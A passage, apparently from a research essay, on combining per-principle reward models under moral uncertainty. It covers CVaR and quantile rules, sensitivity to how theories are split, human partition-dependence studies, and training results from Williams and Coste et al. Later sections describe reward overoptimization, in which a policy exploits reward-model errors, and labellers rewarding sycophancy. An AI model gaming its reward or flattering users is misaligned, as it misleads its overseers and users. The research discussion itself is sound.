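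The proposal has an awkward consequence for CVaR and the quantile, which require all the views to share a unit and a zero. If the views do share them, they all belong in one group, and under the rule the developer maximizes expected choiceworthiness over the whole list, with no caution across theories.

A developer might group theories whose values are really comparable, rather than comparable only through a normalization method, then average within each group and apply CVaR across the groups. But this grouping would depend on whether theories have a natural common unit, which has little to do with how strongly they disagree. Strict and lenient versions of a rule against lying may well share a unit, so averaging them would dilute a severe objection from the strict version. Total and average utilitarianism would remain in separate groups even for a response on which they agree.

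### Redescription and refinement

The best defence of sensitivity to splitting is that a finer description may reveal disagreement that the coarser one hid, and a cautious rule should respond to it. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy helps show why. A doctor, Jill, must choose among three drugs for a minor skin complaint. One is a safe partial remedy. One of the remaining two will cure the complaint and the other will kill the patient, but she can't tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100 and death −100, each risky drug has an expected utility of 0.

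Expected utility ranks either risky drug equal to a harmless pill whose outcome is certain to be worth 0. A cautious rule is meant to distinguish them, and CVaR at α = 0.5 does, giving the drug −100 and the pill 0. It couldn't do this if Jill's notes recorded only "average outcome 0". Similarly, if a view's versions score a response 1 and 6.33, listing only their average of 5 omits the separate scores that a cautious rule needs.

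This defence doesn't cover every split. A split is a *redescription* if the new entries give the same scores as the old one and their credences add up to the old credence. It is a *refinement* if some of the new entries give different scores. Sophie's discovery is a redescription as far as her choice is concerned. A redescription shouldn't change a rule's result, and it doesn't change the result of credence-weighted quantiles or CVaR.

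Refinement is harder to judge, because the same score can reflect different beliefs. Marta lists a view with a score of 5 because she thinks everyone who holds it would score the response 5. Leo knows that the view has a strict and a lenient version, and lists their average, also 5, to save time. Marta later learns about the two versions, and both she and Leo list them separately. CVaR falls from 5 to 3.67 for each of them, although only Marta's beliefs have changed.

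The mistake was in the coarse list, which left out a disagreement that Leo already knew about, though Leo might complain that the rule responded to bookkeeping. CVaR should use a person's credence in each possible score for the response, and Leo's credences over scores never changed. On this account, a list of theories is only a way of recording those credences, so theory boundaries have no importance of their own, and a finer list is better when it records the credences more accurately.

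Refinement might never end, since Tracy could list 98 prioritarian weightings or 98,000, but later refinements matter less if they separate versions whose scores are already close. Suppose someone is certain of prioritarianism but unsure of the weighting, and their credence is spread evenly over scores from 2 to 8 for a response. The table divides that range into equal parts, lists one version for each part with its average score, and uses α = 0.2.

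| Versions listed | Mean | Lower quantile | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 8 | 5 | 3.13 | 2.66 |
| 16 | 5 | 3.31 | 2.61 |
| No limit | 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |

CVaR settles quickly and approaches its final value from above, as the theorem on splitting implies. The quantile rises above and falls below its final value before settling. If the merged scores are averages, a developer who has to work with a short list of theories can therefore assume that CVaR is, if anything, too high, whereas the quantile could be too high or too low.

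Refinement also requires honest credences. A critic can always imagine a version of utilitarianism that scores a response −1,000, but listing it is justified only if the developer has some credence in it. Someone's ability to describe a theory doesn't show that the developer has any credence in it.

A newly discovered theory is not a redescription of an existing theory, and it may not be a refinement of one either. Gustafsson draws a similar distinction for options. MacAskill and colleagues assign a measure to options, which keeps variance normalization stable when two versions of an option replace it. It does not keep it stable when someone adds a duplicate beside the original, because the two together have more measure than the original alone.

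Similarly, suppose Sophie reads about a kind of utilitarianism she had never considered. If her 60% was credence in utilitarianism of any kind, the new theory should take its share from that 60%. If the 60% was credence in one specific theory, she may need to take some from non-consequentialism too. Suppose the new theory also scores A at 10 and B at 0, and she gives it 30%, reducing the others in proportion. Non-consequentialism falls from 40% to 28%. With α at 0.3, A now scores higher on the quantile, by 10 to 0, but B still scores higher on CVaR, by 0 to −8.67. Sophie has to judge how much credence the new theory deserves, because she can't work that out by counting theories.

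### Is it wrong to eat chicken, or is it only a question about chickens?

If what matters is the credence in each possible score, it is hard to justify averaging scores within a view but ranking them across views. Reward models usually do this without the developer choosing it. A labeller who applies utilitarianism to medical advice doesn't know whether the patient will recover, so the labeller's score already combines the possible outcomes. The quantile or CVaR then applies only across ethical views.

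Podgorski's *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* illustrates empirical and moral doubt with a poker player who doesn't know whether an opponent is bluffing and a diner who doesn't know whether animals have moral status. MacAskill and colleagues describe a case in which the two kinds of doubt are hard to separate. Sophie is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person, but she isn't sure whether chickens are persons. She has no idea whether her doubt is empirical, about chickens' capacity for certain experiences, or moral, about what it takes to be a person.

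They argue that the kind of doubt she has shouldn't affect her decision. If it did, she might have to work hard to find out which kind it is before ordering dinner.

Averaging within moral views and applying CVaR across them is flawed because the decision can depend on whether a doubt counts as empirical or moral. Suppose eating chicken scores −10 if chickens are persons and 2 if they aren't, abstaining scores 0, and Sophie has 10% credence that they are persons. If her doubt is empirical, she has one moral view, which gives eating an average score of 0.8, so she eats the chicken. If her doubt is moral, she has two views. With α at 0.2, CVaR for eating is (0.1 × (−10) + 0.1 × 2)/0.2, or −4, so she abstains.

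A single calculation over every combination of moral view and empirical fact avoids this. CVaR for eating is then −4 either way. The single calculation also handles cases in which moral and empirical doubt depend on each other. For instance, someone may trust the same adviser about ethics and about a drug's safety, so evidence that the adviser is wrong about ethics also makes the drug seem more dangerous.

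The single calculation also has a drawback, because some ethical views assess risks directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses how someone who thinks it always wrong to kill an innocent person should evaluate an act with a tiny chance of doing so. A view might hold that exposing people to such a risk is wrong even if no harm results. Scoring each outcome separately could miss this wrong unless the description of the outcome includes the risk the agent took.

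### Caution about morality and caution about facts

The chicken case supports treating moral and empirical doubt alike, but it doesn't show how cautious to be about either. Lara Buchak's theory of *risk-weighted expected utility* allows a rational person to give bad outcomes extra weight. An option's value is its lowest possible score plus a weighted sum of the steps up to each higher score. The weight on each step is r(p), where p is the probability of scoring at least that high. If r(p) = p, this is the ordinary expected value, which for eating chicken is −10 + 0.9 × 12 = 0.8.

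CVaR has the same form. Its weight r(p) is zero until p reaches 1 − α, then rises linearly to 1. When α = 0.2, r(0.9) = 0.5, and the result is −10 + 0.5 × 12 = −4. For the lower quantile, r jumps from 0 to 1 as p passes 1 − α.

MacAskill and colleagues would accept Buchak's approach for moral uncertainty only if it is also right for empirical uncertainty. This is a problem for a developer who wants to be cautious across ethical views but use ordinary averages everywhere else.

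A developer could reply that moral errors recur in a way that many empirical errors don't. Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 requests, each with an independent 10% chance of a result worth −10 and a 90% chance of one worth 2. The average result will almost certainly be close to 0.8, and even its CVaR at α = 0.2 is about 0.75. If the 10% is instead credence in a moral view on which the assistant acts wrongly every time, making every result worth −10, the CVaR of the average is −4. The same rule, applied to the assistant's conduct as a whole, is therefore much more cautious about the moral doubt than about the independent risks.

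This is a good reason for caution, but it applies to any error that is correlated across requests, whether moral or empirical. Whether chickens can suffer is an empirical question with the same answer for every meal, so the reply justifies as much caution about it as about the moral question. A developer who accepts the reply should average over facts that vary independently from one request to the next, and apply CVaR to doubts that affect many requests at once.

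Buchak's approach is controversial because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this "global" kind of risk aversion typically violates the *sure-thing principle*. The principle says that if you ought to choose A supposing that something is true, and also supposing that it is false, then you ought to choose A, provided you can't influence which it is. CVaR can violate it across families of theories:

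| View | Credence | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist, first version | 0.25 | 0 | −1 |
| Consequentialist, second version | 0.25 | 0 | 9 |
| Deontological, first version | 0.25 | 10 | 9 |
| Deontological, second version | 0.25 | 10 | 9 |

With α at 0.5, someone who knew that some kind of consequentialism was correct would choose A, which scores 0 to B's −1. Someone who knew that some kind of deontology was correct would also choose A, which scores 10 to B's 9. But someone who doesn't know which family is correct chooses B, because its CVaR is 4 and A's is 0.

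Applying CVaR within each family and then across the two families would restore A as the choice. Calculating CVaR once over all four views favours B, so the choice would again depend on the families.

One form of caution keeps the sure-thing principle. According to the same encyclopedia entry, expected utility theory allows utility to be any increasing function of choiceworthiness, so a person can be risk averse by giving less weight to gains at the top of the scale than to losses at the bottom. One version doubles every score below zero and takes the credence-weighted mean. Eating chicken then gets 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 2, or −0.2, so Sophie abstains whatever kind of doubt she has.

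Dividing a theory's credence among exact copies doesn't change this rule's results. Neither does dividing it among different versions whose average score matches the original's, unless some versions score above zero and others below it. A developer who wants protection against serious wrongs, and can say where wrongness begins on the common scale, might prefer this rule to CVaR. But like MEC, it allows a large enough benefit on one view to outweigh a wrong on another.

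### Doing without theories

If theory boundaries have no importance of their own, perhaps a decision rule shouldn't mention theories at all. Jennifer Rose Carr's 2020 article "Normative Uncertainty without Theories" proposes such a rule. According to Aboodi's *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* (2022), the rule still maximizes expected value, but it distributes credence over normative hypotheses that are not themselves theories. One such hypothesis might be that a fish's suffering is as bad in itself as a human's. Using the rule doesn't require deciding whether two people who disagree about this hold different versions of one theory.

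Carr presents the method as a way to avoid comparing value between theories. Aboodi argues that the difficulty remains, because comparisons of value need justification even when they are not between complete theories. For example, someone unsure how much fish matter still needs a reason to put the different answers on one scale. But Aboodi thinks the method can work in practice.

The idea is attractive for reward models because many of the principles developers use aren't rival theories. "Do not lie" and "respect confidences" can both be true, but giving the principles' models weights that sum to 1 treats the principles as if only one could be true.

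That makes little difference to an average but a large difference to a cautious rule. Suppose a response that lies and also reveals a secret scores 8 if neither act is a grave wrong, and loses 10 points for each one that is. A developer has 20% credence that lying is a grave wrong and 20% that revealing secrets is. The expected score is 8 − 2 − 2 = 4 however the two hypotheses are related. With α at 0.2, the cautious scores are not so stable:

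| Relation between the hypotheses | Expected score | Lower quantile | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one is true | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| Independent | 4 | −2 | −4 |
| Both true or both false | 4 | −12 | −12 |

So a developer who stops using theories must still specify how the hypotheses are related, unless the rule is MEC and the effects are additive. One advantage of complete theories is that a list of them with credences already shows how the answers to the two questions are related, because each theory answers both.

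*There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness* (Côté 2023) presents a more radical challenge. Côté proves that on reasonable and very minimal definitions of a moral theory, expected choiceworthiness is undefined, and that any theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty must have pathological results. Replacing MEC with a quantile or CVaR would therefore not solve the general problem.

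Decision theory has a standard kind of example in which an expected value fails to exist. In one version, an endless list of theories has credences 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and an option's scores under them are 2, −2, 8/3, −4 and so on. Multiplying each score by its credence gives 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Added in that order, these terms have a sum that approaches 0.69. If the same theories are listed so that two negative terms follow each positive one, the sum approaches 0.35. The expected score depends on the order of the list, even though the credence in each theory stays the same.

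CVaR fails here too, because the negative terms alone add up to minus infinity. The lower quantile does exist, and at α = 0.3 it is −2, whatever the order.

A developer with a finite list of reward models won't have this problem, because each model returns a finite number and a weighted average of finitely many numbers always exists. That limits the practical force of Côté's result, but it doesn't make MEC generally independent of how people count theories. A finite list may leave out theories in which the developer has some credence, and in an example like this one the expected score would depend on which theories the developer left out.

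## Experiments with people: how splitting a category changes its weight

Credence weighting cancels the effect of exact copies of a theory, but the credences usually come from asking people to fill in a list of views. If the total credence people give utilitarianism depends on how many kinds of it are listed, the aggregate can still depend on how theories are individuated. Psychologists and decision analysts have tested for this kind of effect with other lists, such as car faults and the attributes of an option.

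### What people do when a list leaves something out

A *fault tree* is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment in *Facts vs. Fears* with a tree of reasons a car might fail to start. A group of 93 students saw six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". They estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips each category caused, making the numbers add up to 100.

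Two more groups, of 29 and 26 students, saw trees with three of the named branches missing. The causes on those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have grown to match. The researchers repeated one of these comparisons with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw a pruned one.

| Participants | Branches removed | "Other" in full tree | "Other" in pruned tree, if consistent | "Other" in pruned tree, as judged |
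|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Most of the missing share went to the branches still visible. In the first student comparison, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%, although nothing about batteries had changed. The mechanics moved "other" about 41% of the way to the consistent figure, against 16% and 28% for the students, so Slovic and colleagues seem a little harsh in calling the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

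*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted 2012), the original report of the experiment, also tested splitting. People judged a branch more important when the tree showed it as two separate branches.

Some of this may not be a mistake. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to test three explanations: that people don't think of causes that aren't listed, that they find the categories ambiguous, and that they trust the list to be nearly complete. If ambiguity is the explanation, someone who sees no ignition branch may count ignition faults under "battery". Similarly, someone who finds no entry for contractualism might count it as a kind of deontology. Their numbers would change because they read the labels differently, even if their beliefs stayed the same.

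### Splitting an objective into attributes

Decision analysts use *value trees* to break a choice into objectives and then into more specific attributes. Someone choosing a flat might have cost, location and comfort as objectives, and divide comfort into size and quiet. Each attribute gets a weight, and the weights sum to 1.

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, gave people trees with the same three objectives, divided into three, four, five or six attributes. The more detailed parts of a tree received significantly more weight. The bias appeared with several ways of eliciting weights, but was somewhat smaller when the analysts inferred the weights from judgments of whole options than when people weighted the attributes one by one. This suggests that a developer who wants weights for a list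 of principles might do better to have people compare complete responses and infer the weights from their choices.

A later experiment, in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, found that dividing an attribute could lower its weight as well as raise it. The proposed explanation is that people's answers mostly reflect how they rank the attributes, and only partly how much more one matters than another.

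A standard formula for turning ranks into weights shows how this could happen. With n entries, the top one gets n points, the next n − 1, and so on down to 1, and each entry's weight is its share of the points. Suppose someone gives utilitarianism 60% credence and deontology 40%. With two entries, utilitarianism gets 2/3 of the weight and deontology 1/3. Splitting utilitarianism into two versions that the person finds equally credible, at 30% each, puts deontology first with 3 of the 6 points and lowers utilitarianism's total weight from 2/3 to 1/2. Splitting deontology into two versions at 20% each instead raises its total weight from 1/3 to 1/2.

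Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object to drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages, because averaging many people's weights tends to make them more equal. If one person weights honesty and fairness 0.9 and 0.1, and another does the reverse, each value averages 0.5, though neither person weights them equally. So a developer who averages stakeholders' survey answers may see a bias towards equal weights that no individual stakeholder has.

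### The pull towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest a general explanation for the bias in probabilities: people start by giving every item on a list the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. They call this bias *partition dependence* because the probabilities depend on how the possibilities are divided up. In five studies, they found it for both separate events and ranges of a continuous quantity. The bias was smaller when people knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too.

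A simple formula captures the idea:

reported credence = (1 − β) × p + β × k/n

Here p is the credence the person would report if the list made no difference, k is the number of entries the view has, n is the number of entries on the list, and β is the strength of the pull, from 0 to 1. At β = 1 the person just counts entries, which is how the earlier 50/50 became 75/25.

Suppose β is 0.5 and someone's p for deontology is 0.4. If utilitarianism and deontology have one entry each, the person reports 0.45 for deontology. If the list has five kinds of utilitarianism, they report 0.28, which is below an α of 0.3, so deontology can no longer set the lower quantile by itself. Adding more kinds of utilitarianism lowers the figure further but never below 0.2, whereas it would fall towards zero if the person relied only on the number of entries.

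The fault-tree results are too large for this formula to explain fully. Even someone who divided 100 evenly, the strongest pull the formula allows, would give 57.1 to the four relevant categories in the full tree and 25 to "other" in the pruned one, a drop of about 32 points. The students' answers dropped by 33 and 38 points, so something else probably contributed. Perhaps people treat "other" as a place for leftovers. Fox and Clemen argue, conversely, that the older explanations of the fault-tree results can't fully account for partition dependence.

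A large replication with 603 American adults recruited online found weaker effects. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated four studies that Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich published in 2003. These studies changed the wording of a question instead of a list. One version asked for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, yes and no. The other asked for the probability that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven.

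The last column below gives the difference between the mean answers divided by the difference between the two even splits. This is a rough estimate of β, and probably too low, because people may not adopt the partition that a wording suggests.

| Question | Even split under each wording | Mean answer under each wording | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest day | 50% and 14% | 31.9% and 26.7% | 15% |
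| Sports | 50% and 14% | 27.7% and 25.1% | 8% |
| Stock price | 50% and 3% | 19.8% and 18.0% | 4% |
| Weather, covering five of seven days | 50% and 71% | 56.8% and 66.9% | 47% |
| Job offer, one of ten candidates | 50% and 10% | 59.9% and 47.5% | 31% |

The difference was clear for both weather questions and for the job offer. Only one of the two statistical tests detected it for sports, and neither did for the stock price. The job-offer result is the most relevant here because participants had read part of a recommendation letter, so they had some evidence, as people with views about ethics do.

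Ding and Feldman found no effect on choices. In the 2003 study, 23% of participants chose a risky bet under the two-way wording and 11% under the other. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the replication did not pay anyone according to their choice, while some participants in the original had a chance of real winnings. Splitting a category seems to affect markets with real stakes. The Journalist's Resource describes a 2013 study of prediction markets, *How Psychological Framing Affects Economic Market Prices in the Lab and Field*, which included an experiment with 192 people betting on financial, sports and weather events.

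### From car faults to ethical theories

None of these experiments measured people's credence in ethical theories. The probability studies come closest, since at most one of several rival theories can be true, just as only one day can be the hottest. The value-tree studies better match principles that aren't rivals, such as "do not lie" and "respect confidences", whose weights measure importance rather than the probability of being true.

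The bias could be larger or smaller for ethics. It tends to be larger when people know less, and nobody learns whether utilitarianism is correct the way a mechanic learns which faults are common by repairing cars. On the other hand, a committed Kantian may hold a firm credence that wouldn't change in response to a questionnaire. Stakeholders who first see the names of the theories on the form seem much more likely to move towards splitting their credence equally among them.

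The experiments also can't show what credences people ought to have. The "consistent" figure of 46.8% in the fault-tree table is only what the students with the full tree said, and their answers may have been biased too, towards causes that took up four of the seven lines. Two groups who give the same causes 46.8% and 14.0% can't both be right, but either could be closer to the truth. Likewise, if splitting utilitarianism raises the credence people report in it, they might be overstating their real credence when given the longer list or understating it when given the shorter one.

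### How far a lower quantile could move

To illustrate the effect of a bias this large, suppose a developer asks people for their credences in six named views and "all other views". A response scores 0 under three of the named views and under "all other views", and 10 under the remaining three. A shorter questionnaire omits the three low-scoring named views, so they fall under "all other views". If people responded as the first group of students did, the total credence in views that give the response a 0 would be 0.468 with the long list and 0.140 with the short one.

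| α | Quantile, long list | Quantile, short list | CVaR, long list | CVaR, short list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5.33 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6.50 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 0.64 | 7.20 |

At α = 0.3, the quantile moves across the whole scale, although every view scores the response as before. The expected score also rises, from 5.32 to 8.60. If a rival response scored 5 on every view, the quantile and CVaR would both choose the rival with the long list and the original response with the short one, while MEC would choose the original with both lists. If the rival scored 7 on every view instead, MEC's choice would also change between lists.

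The quantile changes only if α is above one of the two reported credences and no higher than the other. A smaller bias therefore narrows the range of α at which the quantile jumps, but doesn't make the jump smaller. With the fault-tree figures, that range runs from 0.140 to 0.468. If people shifted as they did on the job-offer question, from 59.9% to 47.5%, the quantile could change only for an α between those figures, and few developers who want a cautious rule would set α that high. But if credence in a view fell by the same 12 points from about 0.35, it would cross an α of 0.3.

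### Correcting the weights

If the pull towards equal shares has a known strength, a developer can reverse it. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* develops a model for doing this with attribute weights, on the assumption that people start from an equal allocation at each branching of the tree and adjust too little. In the simpler formula above, the correction is

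p = (reported credence − β × k/n)/(1 − β)

In the example with five kinds of utilitarianism, this turns the reported 0.28 for deontology back into 0.4. But β is hard to know, and someone who assumed it was 0.2 when it was really 0.5 would get 0.31. The rough estimates from the replication range from 0.04 to 0.47. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's warning about averages also applies, because a β fitted to a group may be wrong for each person in it.

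Subtracting one answer from another can cancel the pull without an estimate of β. Suppose every question sets one possibility against everything else, so that each answer is pulled towards a half. Someone has credences of 0.5 in utilitarianism, 0.4 in deontology and 0.1 in virtue ethics, and β is 0.4. They answer 0.50 for "deontology or virtue ethics" and 0.26 for virtue ethics alone. The pull adds 0.2 to both answers, so subtracting the second from the first removes it and leaves 0.24 for deontology. Doing the same for the other two views gives 0.30 for utilitarianism and 0.06 for virtue ethics. Rescaling the three differences to sum to 1 recovers the original credences. This method assumes that the pull is equally strong in every question, which the replication gives some reason to doubt.

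*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that people's lower and upper probabilities also depend on the partition, so asking for a range instead of a single number doesn't solve the problem.

A developer could instead ask people for their credences in broad families of theories, then ask them to divide each family's credence among its versions. Splitting a view inside a family then can't change the family's total. The choice of families still matters, because someone inclined towards equal shares would give deontology 1/2 if the first question had two families and 1/4 if it had four. Earlier value-tree experiments that Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen discuss also suggest that an attribute gets more weight when it sits higher in the tree, so making a view its own family could inflate its credence.

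A more modest precaution is to give two similar groups of people lists that divide the views differently, then compare the total credence each view receives. If the credence behind a severe objection is 0.35 on one list and 0.25 on the other, whether a quantile at α = 0.3 reflects the objection will depend on which list the developer used. At α = 0.2, it would reflect the objection with either list.

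## Training experiments with one reward model per principle

Copying, splitting or merging reward models can change their combined score, but experiments are needed to show whether this changes how a trained language model behaves. In the closest experiment so far, Williams (2024) trained a separate reward model for each of about a dozen principles and compared seven ways of combining them, including a lower quantile. The choice of combination rule made no detectable difference. This is only weak evidence that individuation doesn't matter, because Williams never copied or split a principle, and the tests could easily have missed a difference between rules.

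### Thirteen principles and seven rules

Six of the thirteen principles that Williams lists have a fairly clear ethical side: ethicality, empathy, bias, toxicity, factuality and sycophancy. The other seven, such as helpfulness, relevance and conciseness, are mostly about the quality of an answer. None of the thirteen is an ethical theory, so the study bears on ethical views only by analogy.

To train the reward models, Williams first had a language model write pairs of responses to prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. For each principle, GPT-3.5-Turbo then picked the better response in each pair. Williams trained one reward model per principle on these choices, combined the models' scores, and used the result as the reward in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The language models trained this way ranged from GPT-2-medium to Llama-2-7b, all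 far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

The table applies the seven rules to the earlier example, in which the utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethical models score response A at 9, 1 and 6 and response B at 5, 4 and 5. The last two columns add one copy of the utilitarian model.

| Rule | A | B | A, after copy | B, after copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (here, equal weights summing to 1) | 5.33 | 4.67 | 6.25 | 4.75 |
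| Minimum | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Soft minimum, temperature 1 | 1.04 | 4.42 | 1.04 | 4.52 |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 4.24 | 4.64 | 5.18 | 4.73 |
| Lower quantile, α = 1/3 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Median | 6 | 5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Geometric mean | 3.78 | 4.64 | 4.70 | 4.73 |

The soft minimum is an average that gives low scores exponentially more weight. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of the n scores.

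When the views conflict like this, the rules lead to different choices even without a copy. Adding one copy reverses the choice under the lower quantile and the variance penalty. A second copy would also reverse it under the geometric mean.

For the weighted sum, Williams used logistic regression to choose the weights that best predicted people's preferences, rather than weighting the principles equally. This protects the rule against exact copies. If the regression gives a model a weight of 0.6 and a copy joins the list, weights of 0.3 on each give the same combined score and fit the data equally well. The other six rules have no fitted weights to adjust for a copy, though an exact copy doesn't change the minimum.

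### What Williams found

Williams first tested how often each combined score favoured the response that people had preferred in the HH-RLHF test set. The rules all did about equally well, and each did better than a single reward model trained on general principles. The combined GPT-2-medium models were slightly more accurate than a single Llama-2-7b reward model with about twenty times as many parameters.

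Williams left the variance penalty out of this test, reasoning that it is meant to affect the size of training steps and so wasn't relevant to accuracy. But the penalty can also change which response scores higher. In the table, before the copy, A has the higher plain mean, and B has the higher score when the penalty is subtracted.

Williams then had crowdworkers and GPT-4-Turbo compare the trained language models. Across 4,238 judgments, crowdworkers had a large preference for the Llama-2-7b model trained with one reward model per principle over one trained with a single reward model. In a second comparison, with 4,281 judgments, a Llama-2-7b model trained with the much smaller GPT-2-medium reward models did about as well as the single-reward version. When GPT-4-Turbo judged, the advantage of separate principles was very large for GPT-2-medium and shrank as model size increased.

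Both human comparisons used the weighted sum, so they provide no evidence about cautious rules. Williams compared models trained with different rules only on GPT-2-medium, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and found the differences "indistinguishable from noise". Williams also notes that Michiel Bakker and colleagues, working in a quite different setting, found that different ways of aggregating people's preferences behaved much alike in practice.

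### Why different rules might look the same

If one response beats another on every principle, the mean, median, minimum and lower quantile can't rank it lower. These rules can therefore differ on fewer pairs of responses when the principles agree more often. Some of Williams's principles were fairly strongly correlated, though sycophancy was only weakly correlated with the rest.

Even when principles disagree, the rules may rank responses alike if the disagreement is about equally large for every response. For normally distributed scores, the lower quantile at α = 1/3 is 0.43 standard deviations below the mean. If every response's scores have a standard deviation of 1, each quantile is 0.43 below the mean and the ranking stays the same. But if one response has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3, and another has a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 1, their quantiles are 4.71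 and 5.07, so the second response ranks higher by quantile despite its lower mean.

A rule could also matter a great deal in rare cases while barely changing the average win rate. Suppose two rules lead to different behaviour on 2% of prompts, and the judge always prefers the first rule's response on those prompts but prefers each rule's response equally often on the rest. The first rule then wins 51% of the time, and reliably distinguishing that from 50% would take about 20,000 comparisons. GPT-4-Turbo also judged only which response was better overall. A response that satisfies most principles but seriously violates one might win such a comparison, even though cautious rules are meant to prevent such responses.

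It is also unclear which cautious rule Williams tested. The formula is a quantile, but the text describes α as "the fraction of reward functions we want to include" and adds that the rule "considers multiple rewards simultaneously". Those phrases could instead describe CVaR, the average of the lowest third of scores. If eleven of twelve models score a response 5 and the twelfth scores it −7, the one-third quantile is 5 but CVaR is 2.

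It is also unclear whether the runs used twelve or thirteen models, and the number changes the rank of the quantile. With linear interpolation, the quantile is two thirds of the way from the fourth-lowest score to the fifth-lowest with twelve models, and the fifth-lowest score with thirteen. Williams published the code, and anyone relying on the null result should check there which rule the runs used and how many models they included.

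### Removing principles

Williams also removed principles one at a time, starting with the one with the lowest weight, and found that accuracy fell as the list got shorter. This experiment varies the number of principles but not how finely they divide the same moral considerations. Dropping "factuality" removes a consideration, whereas merging it with "helpfulness" would partly preserve it.

The first principle removed was sycophancy, which had a negative weight. Its reward model favoured less sycophantic responses, but the people who labelled the data tended to prefer more sycophantic ones. Williams points out that a developer could set that weight to zero or make it positive, which would slightly lower measured accuracy but might produce a better-behaved model. So accuracy at predicting people's preferences is a poor guide to how many ethical principles to include.

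A longer list of principles doesn't always predict preferences better either. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) measures how well a majority vote among written principles predicts people's choices. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between chatbot responses, accuracy fell once the list had more than 20 to 30 principles, because all principles had equal weight and the weaker ones began to outvote the better ones.

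### Ensembles that measure one thing several times

Adding reward models is a well-established way to make training more reliable when they are all meant to measure the same thing. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds. They wanted to address *overoptimization*, in which a language model learns to exploit a reward model's errors, so its score keeps rising while the quality of its responses falls.

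Coste and colleagues used a much larger reward model as the standard of true quality and, in some runs, deliberately mislabelled 25% of the training data. They combined the scores from the five reward models by taking the mean, the minimum or the mean minus a variance penalty. When they sampled many responses and kept the one with the highest combined score, the minimum and the variance penalty prevented overoptimization, but the mean did not in the runs with mislabelled data. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

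They also varied the size of the ensemble. Four models did noticeably better than three, and five did about as well as four in most cases. The models were near-copies by design, but the extra ones helped because a response that exploits one model's error may not get an inflated score from the others. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of three scores is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the true score, and the lowest of five is 1.16 below. When every response has errors of the same size, this lowers all their scores equally.

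Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that if reward models' errors are unbiased, training on a large enough ensemble performs as well as training on the true reward. Enlarging the ensemble doesn't remove errors that the models share. The proof assumes that there is one true reward. But a utilitarian model and a deontological model may each represent its view perfectly and still disagree, and adding more utilitarian models won't bring the average closer to the moral truth unless utilitarianism is true.

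A rule that works well for noise can be a bad one for moral disagreement. In the tests that sampled many responses, Coste and colleagues got the best results by subtracting 0.5 times the variance from the mean score. Suppose two ethical models both score one response 3, and they score another response 4 and 12. Both models prefer the second response, but its combined score is 8 − 0.5 × 16 = 0, so it ranks below the first, whose combined score is 3. The minimum, the quantile and CVaR always rank a response higher if every model scores it higher.

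Training one model on pooled judgments can cause a similar failure. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats principles as voters and requires, at a minimum, that a response preferred to another under every principle get the higher reward. It cites a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues that a linear reward model can violate this requirement even when trained optimally.

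A developer who wants both kinds of protection could train several models for each view, combine the models within each view, and then combine the results across views. Pooling all the models with equal weights would give more influence to the views with more models.

### A lower quantile without a list of models

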